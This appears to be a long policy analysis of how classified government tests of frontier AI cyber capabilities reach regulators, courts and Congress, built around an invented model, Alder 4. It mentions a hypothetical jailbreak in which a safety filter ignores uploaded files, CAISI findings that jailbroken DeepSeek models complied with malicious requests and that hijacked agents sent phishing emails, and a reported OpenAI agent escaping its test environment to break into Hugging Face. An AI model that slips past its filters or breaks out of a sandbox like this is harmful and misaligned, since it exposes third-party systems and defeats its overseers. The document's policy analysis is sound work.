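If a developer can't or won't repair a model, others may have to restrict it or protect whatever it could attack. Much of this work falls to state and European regulators, bank supervisors, and the operators of ports, utilities and hospitals. Few of their staff hold American security clearances. New laws require developers to send some of these regulators a good deal of information, but don't require the NSA to send them any.

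### What regulators receive

| Body | What companies send it | Possible route for a classified American finding | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports, summaries of risks from models used inside the company | A state official with a clearance | Warn operators, while the attorney general can seek penalties |
| New York's AI office, from 1 January 2027 | Incident reports, safety frameworks, ownership details | A state official with a clearance | Write rules, while the attorney general can seek penalties |
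| EU AI Office | Safety reports on the most capable models, incident reports, documents on request | A 2007 agreement on exchanging secrets, if Washington chooses to use it | Test, restrict or recall a model, and fine its developer |
| Federal bank regulators | Banks' reports of serious computer incidents | The Treasury, or their own cleared staff | Give orders to banks and examine their suppliers |

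California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic published its compliance plan in the weeks before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The largest developers must disclose their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, as KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* described when the law was still a bill. The law counts a loss of control that injures someone and a model that dangerously deceives its developer as incidents, but not a bad result in a government test. The developer of Alder 4, the invented model that solved 21 of 60 secret tasks without safeguards, would therefore have no incident to report even if it knew the score.

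The emergency office may forward incident reports to the federal government, but California can't make federal agencies reply. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A confidentiality clause in a testing agreement might therefore override a developer's duty to disclose information to California, though it is unclear whether a voluntary agreement counts as such a contract.

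SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose Alder's developer publishes a report praising its filter, while the company's cleared liaison has learned from the NSA that the filter ignores uploaded files. The people who wrote the report acted in good faith, but a court might attribute the liaison's knowledge to the company. California's attorney general would struggle to bring that case, because the only proof is in a classified report. A state court also generally can't force an NSA analyst to testify without the agency's permission.

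The emergency office has no power to stop Alder's release. It could do more for the ports, since it houses the state's cyber security centre and can warn operators without proving anything against a developer. But even a cleared state official couldn't put any classified part of the Alder report in a warning to uncleared port staff, so the office would need an unclassified sentence from the NSA, perhaps one telling ports to disconnect certain controllers from the internet.

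New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Its new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and has long handled confidential company information. Illinois has passed a comparable law, SB 315.

The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission, which runs the office, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice give the office a safety report by the time they release one of their most capable models. They may black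 out parts of the report if national security law requires them to, so an American developer could leave out anything its liaison had read at the NSA.

The 2007 agreement lets the EU and the United States exchange classified information and requires them to protect what they receive, but it does not oblige either side to share. Even if the NSA sent the Alder report to Brussels, the staff handling it would need clearances, and the office couldn't pass the report to the developer without American consent.

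Bank regulators are the American regulators best placed to hear about a finding. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is a bureau of the Treasury, which helps run the classified benchmarking under Executive Order 14409. But the order's sharing clause, as printed in the Federal Register, doesn't mention regulators, and other agencies have withheld details even from the Treasury.

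Bank supervisors have an advantage over most regulators in that much of their work is informal. An examiner who has heard that Alder 4 is unusually good at attacking payment systems can ask a bank how it would detect such an attack, or advise it to keep Alder away from sensitive code. She doesn't need proof to ask, but to issue a formal order against a bank, the regulator must set out the facts and offer a hearing.

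### The 2015 information-sharing act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share indicators of cyber attacks with each other or the government. It also directs federal agencies to share classified indicators with cleared company representatives and declassified ones with everyone else. It is the legal basis for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's indicator feed.

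The act's protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, according to a court complaint by Protect Democracy (2026), an advocacy group. Congress has extended them several times since, most recently until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks and utilities want Congress to extend them to 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

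Renewing the act would help operators more than it would help anyone trying to judge a model. The act covers "cyber threat indicators", which describe things like malicious scanning, a software vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. That definition easily covers a flaw in a port's controller but not Alder's score of 21, because the score describes what a model can do rather than an attack or a vulnerability in someone's system.

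The flaw in Alder's filter is a harder case. The act defines security controls as protections for an information system and the data in it, while Alder's filter mainly protects other people's systems from Alder's users. An agency that wanted to share the flaw could probably still argue that uploading a file is a way of defeating a security control, but an agency that didn't want to share it could easily reject that argument.

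Even if a finding reached California this way, through the government's main channel for cyber warnings, the state could not use it freely. The act bars state and local governments from directly using the indicators they receive to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement, but it lets them use the indicators to inform rules on preventing cyber threats. Congress included this limit so that companies could share a problem without fear that it would lead to a penalty.

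### GOLD EAGLE

GOLD EAGLE, the June order's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, began work in July 2026. White House (2026) describes a system that takes in vulnerabilities from many industries, ranks them, coordinates checks and helps get software patched. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) says the clearinghouse is also meant to reduce duplicate scanning, which matters to banks that would otherwise all search the same software for the same flaws.

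The programme coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). When the programme launched, the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The programme also seems to depend on the 2015 act. Protect Democracy quotes a senior official as saying at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the act were not renewed. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

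After a classified test, GOLD EAGLE could help with only one part of the finding, the software flaws. Suppose Alder 4 breaks into a replica of a port controller through a previously unknown flaw. If the NSA agrees to release the flaw, the clearinghouse can pass it to the manufacturer and help ports install the patch. This protects the ports from attacks that use the flaw, whether by Alder or anyone else. But the ports don't learn that an AI model found it, or that the same model solved 20 other tasks. If the model solved those tasks by combining weak passwords and careless settings, there may be no software flaw to pass on.

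A patch is still more useful to a small port than a score would be, because its staff can install a patch within a week but can do very little with the news that a model solved 35% of a classified test.

### Trusted partners

Trusted partners get early access to covered frontier models, partly to strengthen the cyber security of critical infrastructure. Under a separate clause, officials are asked to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A utility might therefore get Alder 4 without getting the NSA's assessment of it.

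A partner utility with access to Alder can run it against a copy of its own network and see what it breaks. The result will be more relevant to that utility than an attack on a replica port. Because the utility produced the result itself, the result isn't automatically classified, and the utility could show it to its regulator unless its agreement forbids that. A large power company could do this testing well, but a rural hospital with two IT staff probably couldn't.

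The government has not published who the partners are or how it chooses them. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Such criteria would let a regulator see whether the operators it supervises could qualify, but they would not give anyone access to the findings.

### Ralls and the right to answer

Suppose an official passes a classified finding to a regulator, which then orders Alder 4 off the market. The developer will ask to see the evidence, and American law on whether it is entitled to comes largely from a dispute about wind farms.

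In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four small wind farm projects in Oregon, near US Navy training airspace. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, restricted the projects. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell them. The company never saw the evidence, and it sued.

In July 2014, a federal appeals court ruled that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process, the constitutional requirement of fair procedure. The court said Ralls should first have received notice of the decision, access to the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence. It did not require the government to hand over classified evidence or rule that the wind farms were safe. The parties settled in 2015.

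Alder's developer has a good claim to the same protection, because it owns the model and has contracts to supply it. The executive order's statement that it creates no enforceable rights can't remove a constitutional right. But Ralls would give the developer very little here, because only two parts of the invented report are unclassified: the description of the model and test conditions, and the designation as a covered frontier model. Both are true, so the developer couldn't rebut them.

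The rule works much better when the evidence was never secret. Anthropic understood the June export order to be based on Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5, which was almost certainly unclassified. Under Ralls, Anthropic could have asked officials to confirm that they had relied on the report and to hear the company's reply. It would still have had to deal with their claim of urgency, because courts often let the government act in an emergency and hold the hearing afterwards.

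Ralls therefore gives agencies a reason to classify more. An agency that writes a detailed unclassified summary has to show it to the company and answer the reply, while one that classifies everything owes the company much less. Judges can reduce this problem by reading the classified evidence themselves. Since 2018 the statute on foreign investment has allowed the government to submit classified parts of the record privately to the court when the judge needs them. The judge can then check whether the NSA's report exists and supports the order, but no engineer from the company is there to explain that five days of testing by one team is thin evidence about a filter.

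The Constitution's due process rules also bind state regulators, who would probably not have the secret evidence at all. California, for example, might have only an NSA tear-line, and a judge could reasonably object that nobody in the courtroom could explain how the testers reached its finding.

### TikTok and the public record

In 2024 Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. TikTok challenged the law, and the government gave the appeals court classified evidence that the company's lawyers couldn't see. The court upheld the law in December 2024 without relying on that evidence, and the Supreme Court did the same in January 2025. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the justices had declined to consider the secret material, because such evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns.

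The US government could win without classified evidence because the important facts were public. TikTok collected a great deal of data on Americans, and Chinese law could compel its Chinese owner to cooperate with the state. The judges gave weight to the political branches' prediction about what China might do.

The public record for an order against Alder 4 would be weaker if the 60 secret tasks were the only evidence of danger. The government would also be defending one agency's decision about one product, rather than a law that Congress had debated and passed by a large majority. It could best prepare by building an unclassified case alongside the secret one. Testers could repeat their attacks on public software and let the developer check the transcripts, and a court might then never need to open the classified report.

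This wouldn't work for every finding. A model could look ordinary on public tasks and be dangerous only against a system whose design is secret. The TikTok decisions don't settle what a judge should do then, because neither court needed secret evidence or ruled that it was inadmissible.

### Closed hearings and gisting in Britain

British courts have a formal procedure for such cases. Parliament introduced it for immigration appeals in 1997 and extended it to civil cases generally in the Justice and Security Act 2013. If a judge agrees that disclosure would harm national security, the court hears the secret evidence in a closed session, without the company or its lawyers. A lawyer with a clearance, called a special advocate, represents the company's interests there.

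The advocate can argue that the evidence is weak or that the government should disclose more of it. Once she has read it, she needs permission to discuss the case with the company. Special advocates have also complained for years that they have no practical way to call expert witnesses. That would be a serious handicap in a case about Alder. She could point out that the testers reported low confidence in the score of 4 with safeguards on, but without an expert she would be much less likely to notice that a grading script had counted a failed attack as a success.

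A gist, which is an open summary of the secret case against someone, is meant to help with this. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must learn enough about the allegations to give their special advocate effective instructions. If the government won't disclose that much, it may have to drop the allegation. But in 2011 the Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance was not entitled to the same level of detail when he claimed discrimination.

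The dispute over Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, is closer to an order against an AI developer. In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with the bank because of alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court overturned the order in 2013, partly because the Treasury had given the bank no chance to respond beforehand. The judges had held the court's first closed hearing because the government insisted, and said afterwards that the secret material had not affected their reasoning. In a later round of the case, the Court of Appeal held that the bank was entitled to a gist detailed enough to let it instruct its advocates.

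Two possible gists of the Alder report show how much depends on the wording:

- "Alder 4 presents a serious cyber risk."
- "Testers got harmful help from the public version of Alder 4 by a route that its filter does not check."

The developer can only deny the first gist. The second lets it test every route, and its engineers would probably find the upload flaw within a day. So a gist detailed enough for a fair hearing may also let the developer fix the model and ask the judge to lift the order. An official who had refused to declassify the weakness for the engineers would have the same reasons to resist that gist in court.

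Britain has no general law for ordering an AI model off the market, so nobody has tried using special advocates in a case about a model. American courts have no general system of special advocates, but they have sometimes let lawyers with clearances read secret evidence that their clients couldn't see, notably in cases about prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. A judge could try the same with a developer's outside lawyers.

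The EU AI Office would be closer to the British government's position. It has to state the exact grounds for a measure against a developer and normally hear the company first. In a 2013 immigration case, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities must disclose at least the essence of their grounds, even when the evidence is secret. If the US government shared the Alder report on condition that nobody outside the office heard about it, the office could hardly use the report in a decision. It would do better to ask for one releasable sentence about where to look, then use its own power to test the model and get evidence it could show the developer.

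### How the bills of 2026 treat secret evidence

The main bill before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as H.R. 9925, referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A score of 21 out of 60 would help establish such a risk only if the secretary could connect it to a plausible disaster.

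The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the secretary would have to prove that adequate evidence supports the order and give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied", which is far more than Ralls requires. The hearing provision makes no exception for classified information.

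It is unclear how this would work with an NSA report. The executive branch would probably argue that a general duty to disclose can't override its control over secrets, and a court might agree. A cautious secretary could avoid the dispute by relying only on unclassified evidence. The bill would help supply that evidence by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed independent evaluators. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The NSA's finding might then matter mainly as a reason for the secretary to act faster.

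The developer could still spend weeks without the evidence. A provisional order can last 45 days, whereas Fable was offline for less than three weeks. Courts can't review the order before a final one is issued, except on certain constitutional claims. The developer could ask the secretary to lift it, and the secretary would have to answer within 14 days, but the right to see everything applies only at the hearing. A final order lasts 90 days unless the secretary renews it on new findings. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it as arbitrary or unlawful. The secretary must publish final orders but may redact them for national security, describing each cut and giving the reason for it.

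The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop the NSA from quietly blocking a release on those grounds. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter about Fable reportedly cited a different ground, the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and a future secretary might argue that export controls for that purpose fall outside the bill.

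Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other department could suspend one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, with the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the department would need to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an independent evaluator had reported, and that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either.

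Published accounts of the draft mention no special procedure for classified evidence. Without one, the government could ask the judge to read the NSA's report privately. But a judge who can't defer to the agency would have to decide, after hearing from only one side, whether 60 tasks were enough and whether 15 was a sensible threshold. She might well refuse to grant the order. The department's testing centre, CAISI, would be the obvious source of unclassified evidence that both sides could discuss in court.

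This procedure is much better for a developer than a phone call and a 90-minute deadline, but safety advocates think it protects developers too much. Hashim reports that the judge would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. If the strongest evidence of that harm is classified, the imbalance gets worse, because the company can describe its losses in open court but the government can't describe the danger there. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft after the backlash (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), though the wording it has specifically called imprecise concerns state laws.

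Other proposals would place the decision elsewhere. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would have the Energy Department run evaluations, some of them classified. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune have been negotiating a bill whose draft text was not public when Semafor reported on it. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

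The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. States could no longer impose new duties on developers to disclose test results or thresholds for catastrophic risks, so they would depend more heavily on what the federal government collects. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive some of the reports that developers file federally, including redacted compliance audits. The opt-in also covers evaluators' referrals, but not the NSA's findings.

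## Briefing legislators

Members of Congress will decide whether any of these bills becomes law, and they can see secrets that most regulators can't. They don't need a clearance. The Constitution sets the qualifications for serving in Congress, and nobody can add a background check without amending it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). A new senator can therefore attend a secret briefing in her first week, though most of the people who would turn what she heard into a bill can't attend.

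### Staff and secure rooms

Each House member can have no more than two cleared aides, and the House doesn't give aides temporary clearances while they wait for full ones. Aides in a member's own office also can't access sensitive compartmented information (SCI), the category that protects intelligence sources and methods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). In the invented report on Alder 4, the nine tasks based on a CIA source would probably be SCI.

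Senators also get two cleared aides, and a third if they sit on certain committees, such as Armed Services or Foreign Relations. The Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's AI legislation, isn't on the list, though party leaders can waive the limit. In April 2019, 637 Senate staff had clearances, but only 37 of the 100 senators had staff who could read SCI. Those figures come from *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* by the watchdog group POGO, which found no equivalent count for the House.

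Committee chairs decide which committee jobs need a clearance. The intelligence and armed services committees regularly handle classified material, so they have secure rooms and cleared staff. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the FRONTIER Act before it, and the House Science Committee, which advanced the bill on CAISI, work mostly with unclassified material and may have few cleared staff.

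A member of a committee that writes AI law can ask the House Intelligence Committee to share what it knows. The Intelligence Committee can give her full access, partial access or only a briefing, or it can refuse. It also decides whether she can bring a cleared aide or take notes. For unusually sensitive intelligence, officials can bypass the full intelligence committees and tell only the "Four Corners", the leading member from each party on each of the two committees. If the NSA treated an AI finding this way, the committees that write AI law might never hear of it.

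### What members hear and what they can repeat

The agency that holds a secret largely controls what goes into a briefing, partly because it has the documents. Congressional rules let the member's office or committee decide who needs to know, but the executive branch maintains that the originating agency decides, according to POGO.

The president must by law keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but an NSA test of a commercial chatbot may not count as one. Congress can still press an agency by cutting its budget, issuing a subpoena or holding up a nomination, but members need to know what information is missing to do that well. A member who hears that Alder 4 solved 21 of 60 tasks may not think to ask how many days the testers spent attacking its filter.

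Any notes a legislator takes normally stay in a secure room. House members swear not to disclose classified information without authorisation. Senators take no such oath, but the Senate's ethics committee can investigate leaks.

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in its proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that the clause protected the reading, but not his arrangements for a private publisher to print the papers. In 1979 the Court ruled that the clause did not protect a senator's press releases and newsletters.

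So a senator could announce on the Senate floor that Alder's filter ignores uploaded files, and she couldn't be prosecuted for it. But she would be revealing the jailbreak to attackers before the developer could fix it. Phoning the developer's engineers would be much more useful, but the clause probably wouldn't protect that call.

Both chambers also have procedures for voting to release classified information, even if the president objects. In 2018 the House Intelligence Committee used the House procedure to release a memo about the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, and President Trump did not object. POGO notes that a release by either chamber doesn't declassify the information.

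### From a briefing to a bill

Suppose a member of the Energy and Commerce Committee attends a closed briefing on Alder 4. She hears about the uploaded files and learns that one team attacked the filter for only five days. She decides that developers should have to test every route by which text reaches a model, and that government testers should have to report how hard they tried to break its safeguards.

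| Stage | What she needs | What she has |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | An aide who understands the problem | An aide who knows what she wants but not why |
| Expert advice | Someone outside government to judge whether five days is enough | General advice about testing, since she can't mention this test |
| Hearing | A witness or document to cite | An NSA witness who will answer only in closed session |
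| Committee report | A written explanation of why the law is necessary | A general statement that filters can fail |
| Vote | Evidence to show colleagues and voters | Her word that she has seen something worrying |

Her idea gets through all five stages, but most of the evidence is lost at the first stage. An opponent can then say the bill would impose costs on companies to solve a problem nobody has shown to exist, and she can't correct him.

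The secrecy does less damage to the wording of the law. A clause about uploaded files alone would hint at the flaw, so she would have to cover every route. The broader clause is probably better anyway, because the developer may have fixed this flaw long before the bill passes. Her best chance of winning the vote is to find a public case of the same problem.

### AI briefings in 2026

On 22 April, researchers from a Department of Homeland Security centre let House members try jailbroken models behind closed doors, according to a Politico article reposted by the House Homeland Security Committee. Members talked freely about the session afterwards. Representative August Pfluger told reporters what he had seen was "very scary", and Representative Andy Ogles said most of it was easy to obtain.

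The next day, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the committee's staff in separate classified sessions. An aide gave only the topics, which included the companies' newest models, the security of critical infrastructure and Chinese efforts to copy American AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The classified sessions may well have been more informative, but the jailbreak demonstration gave members something they could use to argue for regulation.

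Anthropic returned on 13 May to show committee members Mythos finding software flaws. The briefing was closed, and Democrats on the committee were still asking for a classified one, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*. The committee's top Democrat, Bennie Thompson, missed the 13 May briefing, as did both leaders of its cyber security subcommittee. One of them, Delia Ramirez, was due to get a summary from staff. All three could have watched a recording of an open hearing.

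Companies have their own interests and choose what to show in these sessions. At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, and some members asked how it affected the government's use of Mythos. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to brief officials and lawmakers on the company's next models in late July, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). If agencies shared the government's own test results, members could use them to check what companies tell them.

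A closed session doesn't have to involve classified information. In July, members of two House committees played a war game about China obtaining AI as capable as Mythos. The organisers used an AI agent trained on public information, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). Members could presumably share much of what they learned with staff who lack security clearances.

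### Senator Warner's remark about Mythos

An anonymous official told the Associated Press that Mythos found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computer systems within hours during a test with intelligence agencies (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Senator Mark Warner had already mentioned the test at an open hearing on 11 June, citing the head of the NSA, and said that the model "broke into" almost all the classified systems. But the official said that finding flaws within hours didn't mean the model could exploit them that quickly.

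This difference matters for legislation. If Mythos only found the flaws, Congress might want agencies to use it to repair their systems, but the case for restricting who can have it is stronger if it broke in. Warner may have simplified what he heard, or the official may have been willing to confirm only part of it. The NSA declined to comment, so a senator without access to the test report cannot tell.

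### What members did next

The legislative proposals that followed mostly cited public events. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Representative Suhas Subramanyam then sought to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In November, 26 House members founded an AI safety caucus, and its co-chair cited the same breach (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The caucus plans to have developers, independent experts and officials brief lawmakers.

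An Anthropic researcher's public resignation largely motivated the Senate bill that Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating, according to a Semafor report cited by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. This doesn't rule out the influence of secret briefings, since a member who acted because of one would still have to give a public reason.

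Other members wrote to the administration for information. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his order restricting two models, Fable and Mythos, and for the standard of evidence he had applied (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). They included even Jay Obernolte, who leads the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would regulate this kind of decision. Later that month, Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its results.

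### The senators' letter of 3 August

In August, five Democratic senators, including Warner, sent the administration nine questions. The full text is in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The senators asked how officials decide that a model is too dangerous, which agencies are responsible, and whether independent experts can take part in the testing. They also asked how a company can challenge a decision, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable flaw or an unacceptable capability.

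The senators asked what legal authority officials rely on when they informally press a company to change a model, especially if they threaten export controls, and how they record those requests. A record would help Congress judge cases like the Fable shutdown, in which the two sides gave different accounts of what officials had said by phone.

None of the questions is about a particular model's score, so officials could answer most of them without revealing secrets. Some of the answers would also be in the voluntary testing framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the executive order doesn't classify the framework. Still, the White House planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already read a draft and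 sent joint comments, according to a Politico report cited by Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. By these accounts, the companies knew more about the rules than many of the legislators responsible for overseeing them.

The senators asked for an unclassified response within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary", meaning a separate document for the parts that must stay secret. Congress's annual intelligence authorisation acts take the same form, with a public text and a classified schedule of spending. For the Alder report, the unclassified response could state that some attacks got past the safeguards and that testing was brief. The annex could give the scores, the threshold and the evidence.

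If the main answer is unclassified, uncleared aides can draft from it, outside experts can criticise it and members can quote it in a debate. Cleared staff can compare it with the classified annex and object if it is misleading, which would give Congress a check that the developer lacks when it receives a tear-line. However, the agency still decides what goes where and could put everything useful in the annex. Senators could then complain about a nearly empty public answer, whereas a bad oral briefing leaves them with very little they can show anyone.

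Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to his office's announcement (2026), so he has better access to secret briefings than almost any other legislator. Although he may already have known some of the answers, he signed a letter asking for a public version.

### Britain's two committees

In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, drawn from both houses and nominated by the prime minister. The Official Secrets Act binds them, and they regularly read highly classified material from the intelligence agencies. They send their reports to the prime minister, who can remove passages that would harm the agencies' work. Asterisks show readers where text has been removed. The committee's report on Russia reached the prime minister in October 2019 but wasn't published until July 2020.

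The House of Commons science and technology committee oversees the ministry that runs UK AISI. It takes most of its evidence in public and can publish without the prime minister's approval, but its members have no special right to read classified findings. In May 2024 it raised concerns about reports that some developers had not let UK AISI test their models before release, and it wanted the government to name any that refused.

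If GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, helped UK AISI test Alder 4, the intelligence committee could ask to see GCHQ's secret evidence. The science committee could ask UK AISI in public whether five days of testing was enough. It isn't clear that either committee could examine the whole test. The intelligence committee has complained for years that security work in ordinary ministries falls outside its remit, and UK AISI is part of one.

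British ministers introduce most legislation, so officials who have read a secret finding can help write the bill. That avoids the drafting problem the American legislator had with Alder. But most members of Parliament would still have to vote without seeing the evidence.

### What past briefings achieved

Experience with surveillance suggests that a briefing alone is weak oversight. In July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a secret briefing on warrantless surveillance. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Cheney, he said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Because he couldn't consult his staff or a lawyer, he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, let alone endorse it. He kept a copy of the letter in a secure room, and the public learned of the letter only after newspapers exposed the programme in 2005.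 A legislator briefed on a secret AI benchmark would have much the same difficulty.

The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records is an even better test, because Congress dealt with it before and after it became public. In 2011 the Justice Department prepared a classified description for members to read before they voted on renewing the law used to justify it. The House Intelligence Committee offered briefings but did not pass the document on to the rest of the House. Senator Ron Wyden knew the details but could only warn that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government interpreted the law. Congress still renewed the law that year, but it ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked documents about the programme.

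Public pressure was decisive in that case, but it would not always lead to better decisions on AI. A frightening score without context could lead Congress to ban a useful model. Publicity can also expose sources, which is why these programmes were secret.

Sometimes members understand the danger and still disagree about what to do. In March 2012, the Obama administration gave senators a classified demonstration of a cyber attack on New York's power supply to win support for a cyber security bill. Senators blocked the bill in August and again in November. Many opponents accepted that the threat was serious but objected to new regulation of private companies. A more detailed briefing on Alder 4 would not settle that kind of disagreement.

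A member can also push for disclosure without revealing much. In February 2024, the chair of the House Intelligence Committee, Mike Turner, publicly warned of a serious national security threat and asked President Biden to declassify the information. A congressional aide said the threat concerned a Russian anti-satellite weapon, as Knickmeyer (2024) reported in *House Intelligence Committee chair warns of national security threat*. The White House confirmed the general nature of the threat the next day, but Turner had already alarmed people before they knew what the danger was, and critics accused him of putting sources at risk.

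These cases are probably worse than average, because the public seldom hears when closed oversight works, such as when an agency drops a bad plan after a senator objects. The best-documented success involved much more than briefings. Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed more than six million pages of records on the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. They concluded that the agency had given Congress inaccurate information about the programme, though the CIA and most of the committee's Republicans disputed parts of their report. The committee published a 500-page summary in December 2014, more than five years after the investigation began. An investigation of an AI model would have to move much faster to affect the model's release.

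## What the public is told

The public depends mostly on what officials decide to publish, since it gets no closed briefings. American officials have published far more about Chinese models than about American ones.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

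The safeguards differed much more. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

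A bank choosing a model for its customer service software could use those figures without a clearance or access to the questions in the private benchmarks, which CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies.

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as showing that "American AI dominates". That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is hard to imagine the department putting out a similar press release if DeepSeek had won.

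NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), released on 1 May, covers capability and cost but not safeguards. CAISI judged the model to be about eight months behind the leading American models. Going by DeepSeek's own figures, the gap would be about two months.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Are the questions public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | Yes |
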